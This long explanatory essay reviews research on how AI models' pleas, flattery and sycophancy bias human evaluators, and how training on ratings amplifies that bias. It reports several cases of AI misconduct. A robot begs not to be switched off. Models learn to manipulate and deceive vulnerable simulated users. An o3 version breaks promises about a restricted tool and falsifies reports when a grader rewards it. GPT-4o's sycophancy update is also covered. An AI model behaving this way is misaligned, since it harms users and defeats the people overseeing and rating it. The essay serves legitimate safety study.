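Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested how people respond when a robot pleads not to be switched off. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, and with others it kept to the task. An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off. With 43 of the 85 participants, the robot said it was scared and begged them not to.

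Thirteen of those 43 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Participants who switched it off took 10 seconds on average after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. They hesitated longest, for more than 14 seconds, when the robot that pleaded had previously kept to the task. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with the impression these participants had formed of the robot. If so, a plea can make people hesitate even when the machine hasn't first built a friendly relationship with them.

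The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on for their reasons, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Others said they had simply been given a choice, wanted to see what it would do next, or worried about pressing the wrong thing. Leaving the robot on had no downside for them, so even mild pity could be reason enough to do it. Most people who heard the plea still switched the robot off.

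Most of the students were taking technical degrees, so the plea worked on some people who probably knew more about machines than average. The researchers also measured "technical affinity", meaning enthusiasm for and trust in technology. Enthusiasts hesitated longer after a plea, while people with little enthusiasm switched the robot off about as quickly with or without one. This difference in the plea's effect fell just short of statistical significance. Enthusiasm is also not the same as understanding, and an enthusiast might pause out of curiosity. Still, the result gives no reason to think that people who like technology are harder to sway emotionally, and many people who evaluate AI models presumably do like it.

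The participants knew that Nao was a machine, but the researchers told them the session was a test of a new algorithm, when an experimenter in another room was actually choosing the robot's responses from a script. Nobody told the participants that the plea was meant to influence them, so the study can't show whether a warning would have helped.

Pity also doesn't always change what people do. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier repeat of Milgram's experiment with a robot in place of the stranger. The participants showed compassion and unease, yet all of them gave the maximum shock, compared with 40% in Milgram's corresponding experiment with a human. In another study, everyone followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer, although most giggled or laughed as they did it. An experimenter told participants what to do in both studies, whereas Nao's users were free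 to choose. This difference suggests that clear instructions can keep evaluators acting as intended even when they feel sorry for the model.

### Being left out by a computer

People felt something on behalf of the virtual woman and the robot. Praise and rejection affect how people feel about themselves, and knowing that the praise or rejection comes from a machine may not help much either. Psychologists study rejection with Cyberball, an on-screen game of catch in which the other two players soon stop throwing the ball to the participant. People who are left out report lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence.

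Zadro and colleagues (2004), in *How low can you go*, expected being left out to hurt less if the other players were not human. In their first study, they convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer, but being left out affected them about as badly as it affected those who believed they were playing with real people. In the second study, they also told some participants that the other players were following a script, so dislike could not be the reason for leaving anyone out. Being left out was still similarly unpleasant.

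The second study comes closest to testing knowledge of mechanism, because the participants knew why the ball never came to them. Zadro and colleagues took the results as evidence of an automatic sensitivity to even the slightest hint of exclusion. The evidence is limited because participants reported their own feelings after the game, and part of the effect may have come from the frustration of having nothing to do. Finding no difference between two groups also does not prove that there is none. Still, if people can be hurt by a snub they know is automatic, they might also be pleased by an automatic compliment. Experiments on computer flattery have tested this.

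### Sympathy in writing

Evaluators of chatbots usually have only text to respond to. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested whether an "AI" label makes a sympathetic text seem less sympathetic. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each participant read five. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing, regardless of who actually wrote it.

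Among the 641 people in the first experiment's final sample, the label made no significant difference. On a five-point scale of how motivated the author seemed to engage with the friend's feelings, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 under the AI label and 4.32 under the human label. The actual author mattered more, with GPT-4's advice scoring higher than the human advice for overall quality and for two of the three kinds of empathy the researchers measured.

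Earlier studies did find a penalty for the AI label, including some in which people received responses to their own emotional experiences. Knowing that a machine wrote a sympathetic reply may matter more when the reply is addressed to the reader. Festor and colleagues had also picked the texts that other readers had judged most human, which may have made the AI label less convincing. The label was also easy to overlook. The researchers excluded 288 of the 931 people who started because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions, even though the task had reminded them of the supposed author three times. Annotators halfway through a long shift may also stop thinking about how the model works, and then they can't apply what they know.

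### A chatbot that pleads

*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a game that tested how people respond to a model's written pleas. Caviola and his colleague Carter Allen instructed one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models to act as if it could feel. In each of three rounds, participants chose whether to "harm" the model for a small bonus. The model described its suffering at length and begged them to stop if they did, and thanked them in equal detail if they didn't.

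Before and after the game, participants rated the model's capacity to suffer on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as a human). The average rose from 9.5 to 15.1. Caviola concludes that most people thought the pleas were pretence. As a group, the participants were almost as sceptical after the game as before it, though a minority may have changed their minds a good deal without moving the average much.

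Their behavior looks quite different. Caviola reports that participants harmed the model in about 1.8 of the three rounds on average. The abstract of the game's paper, *Moral Concern for AI*, gives 1.4 rounds for 498 American participants. By either figure, people who thought the model could barely suffer, if at all, gave up the bonus roughly half the time.

The reasons participants gave for sparing the model suggest that they acted on moral principles, not on feelings that the pleas had stirred without changing their beliefs. Many said that harming the model was "just wrong", that it reflected bad character, or that someone who did it might go on to harm others. A person can follow such principles without feeling any pity. Somebody who thinks that a model might suffer slightly can also reasonably decide that a small bonus isn't worth the risk. If participants spared the model for reasons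 like these, the game didn't show emotional manipulation as defined earlier, because nothing had bypassed their reasoning.

The pattern over time fits an emotional explanation better. Participants became less willing to harm the model in later rounds, by which time many had read its pleas. But some may have wanted to make up for an earlier choice or to look decent to the researchers, and people's explanations of their own behaviour are not always accurate. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with some participants harming a model that didn't plead, and measure what participants felt at the time.

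In other games, people have treated machines worse than they treat people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues) reports nine experiments in which participants played economic games with either a human or an AI partner. Participants trusted the AI to cooperate as much as a human would, but were less willing to cooperate in return. Knowing that the partner was a machine made people more selfish without lowering their trust in it. These games measured cooperation, not responses to distress, so they don't contradict the results with the pleading chatbot.

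An evaluator's stated beliefs are therefore a poor predictor of their behavior. Someone who rates a model's capacity to suffer at 10 out of 100 might still test it gently, on principle or out of pity, while another evaluator might feel sorry for the model and still test it as harshly as the instructions require.

### Whether experts see less mind in models

Technical understanding might still protect evaluators indirectly, by making them less inclined to see a mind in a model. The general public already sees little mind in AI. In a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, which Caviola summarises, a third of participants said ChatGPT had no subjective experience, and the median rating was 16 out of 100. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people generally credited 14 AI systems with a low to moderate ability to think and act, though always more than they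 credited to inanimate objects.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as having perceptions and feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had it, and the median member of the public gave 5%. The averages were higher, at about 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group gave far larger figures.

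The groups disagreed more about what a model's behaviour implies. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of the researchers thought this. An evaluator who thinks a model could do such work without subjective experience has less reason to infer from a moving reply that the model feels anything.

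However, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 10%, compared with 25% for the public. The two groups' forecasts of when it might arrive didn't differ significantly. Understanding how today's models work may make people doubt that these models feel anything but leave them more open to the idea that later ones could.

The survey compared two groups that differ in many ways besides technical knowledge, so it can't show that the knowledge caused the difference. It also asked for considered opinions, while no chatbot was pleading with respondents or flattering them. Such opinions depend heavily on the question. When Dreksler and colleagues asked in the abstract when AI would have a 50% chance of subjective experience, the median answer from both groups was 2050. In another study that Caviola describes, participants imagined an hour-long video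 call in the year 2200 with Emma, an AI that looked and behaved exactly like a person. They read that all experts agreed Emma had real feelings. Even so, 70% of them attributed more feeling to an ant than to Emma.

Using chatbots may have the opposite effect to technical knowledge. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more subjective experience to it. This is a correlation, so long use may make a model seem more conscious, or people who already see it as conscious may enjoy talking to it more. The finding seems to conflict with Heyselaar's view that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar, although a person could stop being polite to a chatbot and still come to believe that it has experiences.

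Many evaluators both understand how models work and spend a lot of time talking to them. A safety tester who has published papers on neural networks may also talk to the same model every working day. Neither survey shows whether technical knowledge or frequent use would influence such a person more, since frequent users may not know how a model works and AI researchers may not spend much time talking to one.

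## How feelings enter ratings, and how training amplifies them

Pity for a model, or pleasure at its praise, changes a rating only if the evaluator treats the feeling, knowingly or not, as evidence about the answer. Psychologists have studied this use of feelings since the early 1980s, mostly with moods unrelated to what people were judging.

### Moods as evidence

In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked people to describe a happy or sad event in vivid detail, then say how satisfied they were with life in general. They told some participants that the room they were in tended to make people feel depressed. Sad participants who were told this rated their lives about as highly as people whose mood hadn't been altered, while other sad participants gave lower ratings. Both groups had just recalled a sad event, so gloomy thoughts alone can't explain the difference. The feeling itself seems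 to have lowered the ratings, and it stopped doing so when people had another explanation for it.

*Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) explains such results by proposing that people ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and treat the answer like any other evidence. They ignore a feeling once they trace it to something irrelevant. But they are "more sensitive to their feelings than to where their feelings come from", so they usually assume a feeling concerns whatever they are looking at.

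Blaming the room for their mood helped only people who were sad. A second experiment from 1983, done by telephone, found the same asymmetry. People reported being less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones, unless the interviewer first asked about the weather. The question raised ratings on rainy days but did not lower them on sunny ones. The weather effect now looks doubtful, because in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found almost no link between daily weather and life satisfaction among more than a million Americans.

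Schwarz now thinks that a bad mood signals a problem and prompts careful analysis, including of the mood itself, while a good mood signals that all is well. He and Clore first thought that people looked for a cause of sad moods because such moods were unusual. That search should have distracted sad people from other tasks, but in a 1990 experiment, sad participants thought a persuasive message through more carefully than happy ones did.

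Knowing how a model works could give an evaluator an explanation for a bad mood, as the room did in the 1983 study. A tester who feels gloomy after reading Gemma's breakdowns can attribute the gloom to text that training produced and set it aside. An annotator who has just enjoyed a compliment may see no reason to look for a cause, and may also check the answer less carefully. If the 1983 pattern carries over, understanding should protect people better against a model's expressions of distress than against its flattery. That prediction rests on small studies of mood, in which nobody was judging the thing that had caused the mood.

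This last difference makes flattery harder to discount. Pleasure at a compliment is a response to the answer itself, unlike gloom caused by rain. It is reasonable evidence that a user would enjoy the answer, but poor evidence that the answer is true. An annotator asked only which of two answers is "better" could be judging either enjoyment or truth.

Distrusting every pleasant feeling can also lead to errors. According to Schwarz, people who discount a feeling rely on other information if they have it, and tend to overcorrect if they don't. An annotator who can check a calculation can ignore the model's charm, but one who is judging advice about a friendship might mark down a kind answer that was right.

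### Praise that people know is empty

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether praise still affects people who know that it means nothing. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise that seemed to reflect their work, some received praise that they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest received neutral feedback. Those who got the empty praise felt better than the neutral group, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer higher. Their responses were similar to those of people who thought the praise was sincere.

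These participants knew they would be complimented whatever they did, yet their ratings still rose. But the study had only 41 people in three groups, or about 14 per group, and it comes from the same line of research as the politeness experiment that Heyselaar could not reproduce. It is better evidence that empty praise can sway a rating than of how much or how often it does.

A later experiment suggests that people might resist praise less when it comes from a machine. When a teacher praises a student for solving an easy problem, the student may wonder why and conclude that the teacher thinks little of their ability. Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, repeated a 1986 study of praise and blame between people, with computers giving the feedback. Participants responded to the computer's feedback but took it at "face value",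 and seemed unwilling to reason about its intentions as they would with a person.

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as mere software may be similarly unsuspicious because they assume software has no motives. This is a mistake if training has rewarded the chatbot for pleasing people. Knowing about that reward is closer to knowledge of intent than of mechanism, although an engineer may have both.

Experience with computers didn't help either, at least in a 2004 study by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reports that flattery from a computer affected only the participants with a lot of computer experience. They tended to believe what the computer told them, felt better for it and judged its performance more favourably. Most of the computer users the researchers had informally asked beforehand expected the reverse, that experienced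 users would be less inclined to treat a computer like a person.

Johnson and Gardner suggest that practice makes a task automatic, so experienced users pay less attention and respond out of social habit. If they are right, an annotator on the five-hundredth comparison of the week could be more open to flattery than a newcomer. Heyselaar's novelty account predicts the opposite. Johnson and Gardner caution that very little evidence links experience to social responses to computers.

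*Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) reports a follow-up experiment by the same researchers, in which 60 students rated a text and ranked survival items, and could revise their answers after seeing a computer's suggestions. Some worked alone, some in a team of people, and some in a team that included the computer. Experience again made a difference, but this time the experienced students were less receptive to the computer when it was a teammate. They rated its information at 4.6 on average, compared with 6.1 among experienced students who worked alone, and their answers stayed further from its suggestions.

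The researchers interpret this hostility as social too, since groups often reject a member who lets them down. But a theory that can explain both liking a computer and rejecting it is hard to disprove, and only 28 of the students counted as experienced. Using computers a lot also doesn't mean knowing how they work. The safest conclusion is that experience doesn't reliably protect people from flattery. It is unclear whether experience makes them more vulnerable.

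### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers have now tested modern chatbots in much larger experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models side with the person asking for advice. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, choosing only those where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

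The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up the chatbot either to take the user's side about as often as commercial systems do, or not to.

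Replies that took the user's side made people feel more in the right, by an average of 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

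They also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. A developer collecting ratings would see this as evidence of a better model.

In an experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the apparent source of advice changes its effect. AI wrote all the replies, but they told half the participants that a person had written theirs and the other half that an AI had. Participants who believed a person had written the advice rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted its author more. But the label had no significant effect on how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, and labelling the advice as AI-written did not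 significantly reduce the influence of sycophancy on either.

This kind of scepticism would do little to protect the ratings that developers collect. An annotator usually compares two answers and knows that AI wrote both. If that knowledge lowers the annotator's opinion of each by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. The reward model learns only from that gap. Sycophancy does affect the gap, and in the labelling experiment it raised perceived quality by 0.90 points.

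Agreement with the user mattered much more than friendly wording. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how people rated the reply's quality or judged the dispute. An annotator who has learned to watch for gushing compliments could therefore miss a dry paragraph that concludes the user was right.

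These experiments have no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the higher ratings may partly reflect annoyance at criticism. The participants were also judging advice about their own disputes, real or imagined. Many annotators rate answers to a stranger's question and, with no stake in the dispute, might care less whose side the model takes. But red-teamers and testers often rate conversations they took part in, so they are more like the participants in Cheng's live chat.

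### How selection magnifies a small bias

A slight preference for pleasing answers can have a large effect once a developer selects heavily on ratings. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose a rater gives each answer a score

score = quality + b × appeal

where appeal means whatever pleases or moves the rater without making the answer better. Quality and appeal vary independently from one answer to the next, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number b is the rater's susceptibility. A perfectly impartial rater has b = 0.

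Now suppose the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This is a simple stand-in for training. Scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + b²), so the winning score is on average m × √(1 + b²), where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Among answers with a given score s, the average appeal is s × b / (1 + b²). Putting the two together gives

expected appeal of the winner = m × b / √(1 + b²)

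For 100 answers, m is about 2.51. The table gives the winner's expected appeal, in standard deviations above the average answer, for a rater with b = 0.5 and for one who is half as susceptible.

| Answers to choose from | Appeal if b = 0.5 | Appeal if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.79 |

Halving the rater's susceptibility removes a little under half of the selection for appeal. A reduction of that size is worth considering because warnings have roughly halved persuasion in some experiments, although persuasion and b are different measures. Choosing from more answers can cancel the gain. The less susceptible rater choosing from 1,000 answers picks a more appealing winner (0.79) than the more susceptible rater choosing from ten (0.69).

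The less susceptible rater, with b = 0.25, would also look excellent in an audit. Appeal accounts for only about 6% of the variation in this rater's scores, which correlate at 0.97 with true quality. Selecting by score exposes a bias that would be hard to notice in any single rating.

The winning answer is better as well as more appealing. An impartial rater choosing from 100 answers would pick one 2.51 standard deviations above average in quality, and a rater with b = 0.5 would still pick one 2.24 above. A developer who tested the resulting model would find a real improvement in quality mixed with the added appeal.

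A natural remedy is to ask more people. Suppose that each rater's score also includes random noise with a variance of 1, independent of everyone else's, and that the developer averages the scores of k raters. The correlation between the average score and appeal is then

b / √(1 + b² + 1/k)

With b = 0.5, averaging scores from 25 raters, rather than using one rater's score, raises the correlation with quality from 0.67 to 0.88, but it also raises the correlation with appeal from 0.33 to 0.44. Averaging reduces noise but keeps whatever influences all the raters in the same direction.

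Differences in raters' tastes would partly cancel out, but enjoying being told you are right may be widely shared. In Cheng's experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies higher across scenarios, and no personal trait the researchers measured significantly changed this effect.

Real training could produce more or less appeal than this model predicts. The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits selection, while repeated rounds of training increase it. Quality and appeal are also probably not independent. Rewarding appeal can do some good when people are pleased by an explanation's clarity, but it would reduce quality more than the model implies when they are pleased by false reassurance.

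### The GPT-4o update

Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025 in an OpenAI product with 500 million weekly users, although the evidence comes from two accounts by the company itself. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the longer one, it adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

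The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who press those buttons are acting as evaluators, perhaps without realising it. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons.

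Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. It had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced model designers had also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported even though the company had been discussing that risk for some time.

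OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The problem was clear within two days, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then withdrew the update.

At least some of the experts in this episode were not taken in by the chatbot. They felt that something was wrong, and that feeling turned out to be better evidence than the numbers. They may have had an advantage over ordinary users because they knew earlier versions well and had studied how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. Although expertise protected these individuals' judgement, it did not protect the company's decision. They couldn't say what was wrong, and OpenAI gave their vague unease less weight than favourable data from users, which partly reflected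 how the model made people feel.

OpenAI later said that problems with a model's personality could block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

### Models that learn what earns approval

The GPT-4o update made a model flatter people in general, but training on feedback can also produce manipulation aimed at particular people. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and automated filtering helped in some settings and backfired in others.

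The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a weakness that few of its raters have, although it can't show how often real people reward manipulation, because the users were simulated. Hiring resistant evaluators to check the finished model could fail to reveal the problem, since the model could behave well with them and still manipulate more susceptible users.

A model could learn to please its raters without representing them at all, because training kept the answers they liked. It might instead learn to work out what the grader, meaning whatever process scores its answers, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues its developer's aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

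To separate the two, the researchers gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then measured

gap = (rate of style X when the grader prefers X and the leadership prefers Y) − (rate of style X when the grader prefers Y and the leadership prefers X)

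A large positive gap means the model follows the grader when the two disagree. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had learned to please.

They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, while its leanings between other authorities changed comparatively little.

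One test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version broke its promises about as often without the documents, so they had not taught it to cheat, but it became more honest when it believed that honesty would score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports.

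None of this involved emotion. The grader in these documents was an automated process that scores code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their result would apply to emotional pressure only if models that learn from human preferences became reward-seeking in conversation as well as in coding, and learned that people reward answers that move them emotionally. The researchers think the first condition is possible, and suggest that a chat model may be most aware of what earns rewards when it is chatting. Cheng's ratings give some support to the second, at least for agreement.

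The inference is weaker for guilt and pleading than for flattery. People rated agreeable advice more highly, but it is unclear whether annotators reward a model for sounding distressed, and some would surely mark it down. A reward-seeking model that modeled its raters well enough might learn to plead only with those who respond to pleading, much as the models in the simulated-user experiment singled out the vulnerable 2%.

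## What warnings and lessons about AI do against persuasion

A model that has learned what wins approval would do less harm if people could learn to resist it. To help them, researchers have tried short warnings that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them, and lessons on how language models work. The experiments mostly measure political opinions, not judgments of a model. But the researchers assigned the warnings and lessons at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of their effects, which surveys comparing AI researchers with the public can't provide.

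### How far chatbots can move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders of different skill levels. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Compared with a non-political chat, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and the AI models by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, did not make them significantly more persuasive.

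The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

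Knowing more about the policy, which is different from knowing about AI, helped a little. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to give Save the Children part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence. Participants said the model stirred their emotions more than the fundraisers did, but they also rated it higher on every other technique the researchers asked about.

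These effects faded. After five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. This fading wouldn't protect an annotator's rating, which is recorded within minutes.

AI persuasion was much weaker when the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The third used only the ordinary chatbot. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and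 the single open conversation moved it by 21.

The experiment can't show whether people resist more once they recognise what a chatbot is doing, because the groups also differed in how much persuasion they received. The covert chatbot could argue only when a user happened to raise the policy, whereas the open conversation was meant to persuade from the start. That difference could explain why people changed their minds most when the persuasion was open, so the result isn't clear evidence against warnings.

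Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Evaluators are less free to avoid one. An annotator has to read what the model writes, and the Eleos staff who interviewed Claude Mythos Preview raised the subject of its moral status themselves.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

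Akbulut and colleagues describe nine DeepMind experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read cards that favoured one option, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favour one. In roughly half of those conversations, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear.

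In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but the results hardly differed. Among people who initially disagreed with the side being promoted, about 49% switched to it when the model had orders to manipulate, 46% when it had only a goal, and 31% when they read the cards instead. Across the three subject areas, the model with orders to manipulate did significantly better than the one with only a goal on three of 12 outcomes.

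Counting tactics predicts so little partly because some of them may backfire. Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear tended to produce less change, while those in which it maligned some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news tended to produce more. These correlations were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested. Guilt may put people off, or the model may have used it when a conversation was already going badly.

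Measurement error is another possible reason. A language model counted the tactics, and although it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, it matched human judgements on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. Such errors would make any real connection between tactics and results harder to detect.

Participants also answered questions about their AI literacy, but Akbulut and colleagues do not report whether those who scored higher were harder to sway. The scores would not have revealed much about technical understanding, because the questions covered skills such as identifying the AI in everyday products and using it well at work. Someone could score well without knowing how training works.

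The model argued for one side throughout in both conditions, but another set of answers suggests that many participants didn't notice. When asked whether it had given them "a balanced and objective perspective" on the policy, they gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5 when the model had only been given a goal and 3.5 when it was also told to manipulate.

### Recognising a persuader

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, predict that people resist when they recognise that someone intends to persuade them. For example, a shopper who learns that the sales assistant earns a commission will probably hear "that really suits you" differently. The prediction draws on the persuasion knowledge model (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which describes how people recognise and cope with attempts to influence them. It also draws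 on research into forewarning, which means telling people about a persuasive message before they receive it. This research includes work by Petty and Cacioppo (1977) and two meta-analyses by Wood and Quinn (2003), which pool the results of many studies.

People who recognize an attempt to persuade them could resist it by looking for gaps in the argument and thinking of replies, or simply because they resent being pushed. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain saw political outreach as less acceptable and a greater threat to their freedom when it aimed to persuade. In Britain, the aim to persuade also made people less willing to take part. These results concern how people felt about the outreach and don't show whether its arguments failed.

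The difference matters more for an evaluator than for a voter. An annotator who looks for gaps in an answer will probably rate it more accurately, but one who resents the answer may mark it down even if it is right.

On this theory, technical understanding helps only if it leads people to ask what the system is trying to get them to do.

### A short warning

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning of a few sentences in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, can have motives other than informing people, and can be "prompted" to "persuade or manipulate". It barely explained how a model produces text.

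In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants saw the warning before the conversation and others did not. In the Grok experiment, another group saw the warning and was also told which side the model had been instructed to argue.

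The warning reduced the shift in opinion by 1.81 points out of 100 in the housing experiment. In the Grok experiment, the general warning reduced it by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance, and the more specific warning reduced it by 3.50 points, which was barely significant. In the combined results, the warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%.

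That 48% is an average of percentage reductions. In points, the combined reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42-point average shift among people who saw no warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and opinions moved much further on some topics than on others. "Roughly half" is a fair summary of the proportional effect, but it doesn't mean a warning took four points off a typical eight-point shift.

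Some of those 8.42 points may not have been persuasion. People who happen to give an unusually extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, and here a milder answer counted as movement towards the model. A warning has no obvious way of preventing that. If this tendency accounts for much of the 8.42 points, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than of the measured movement.

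Telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference, perhaps because it is enough to know that a chatbot might have an agenda. But each estimate in the Grok experiment had a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference between the two warnings.

The housing experiment also comes close to testing emotional pressure, because the researchers randomly assigned the model to use either facts or emotional appeals. Orchinik and Rand plot the warning's effect on emotional appeals but don't give the number in the text. They found no significant variation among their 32 separate estimates, so they have no evidence that the warning worked less well against emotional appeals. But only one of those estimates comes from the emotional appeals, and researchers can miss a real difference with a test like this. An emotional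 argument about housing is also different from a compliment to the user or a plea on the model's own behalf.

The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. That is encouraging for using such warnings with evaluators, because a rater who distrusted every answer would be of little use. But the experiments don't show whether people who saw the warning rejected weak arguments and still accepted strong ones, or were just less persuaded by everything the model told them. Schwarz's work on feelings suggests that people who try to discount an influence may overcorrect when they have little other information to use.

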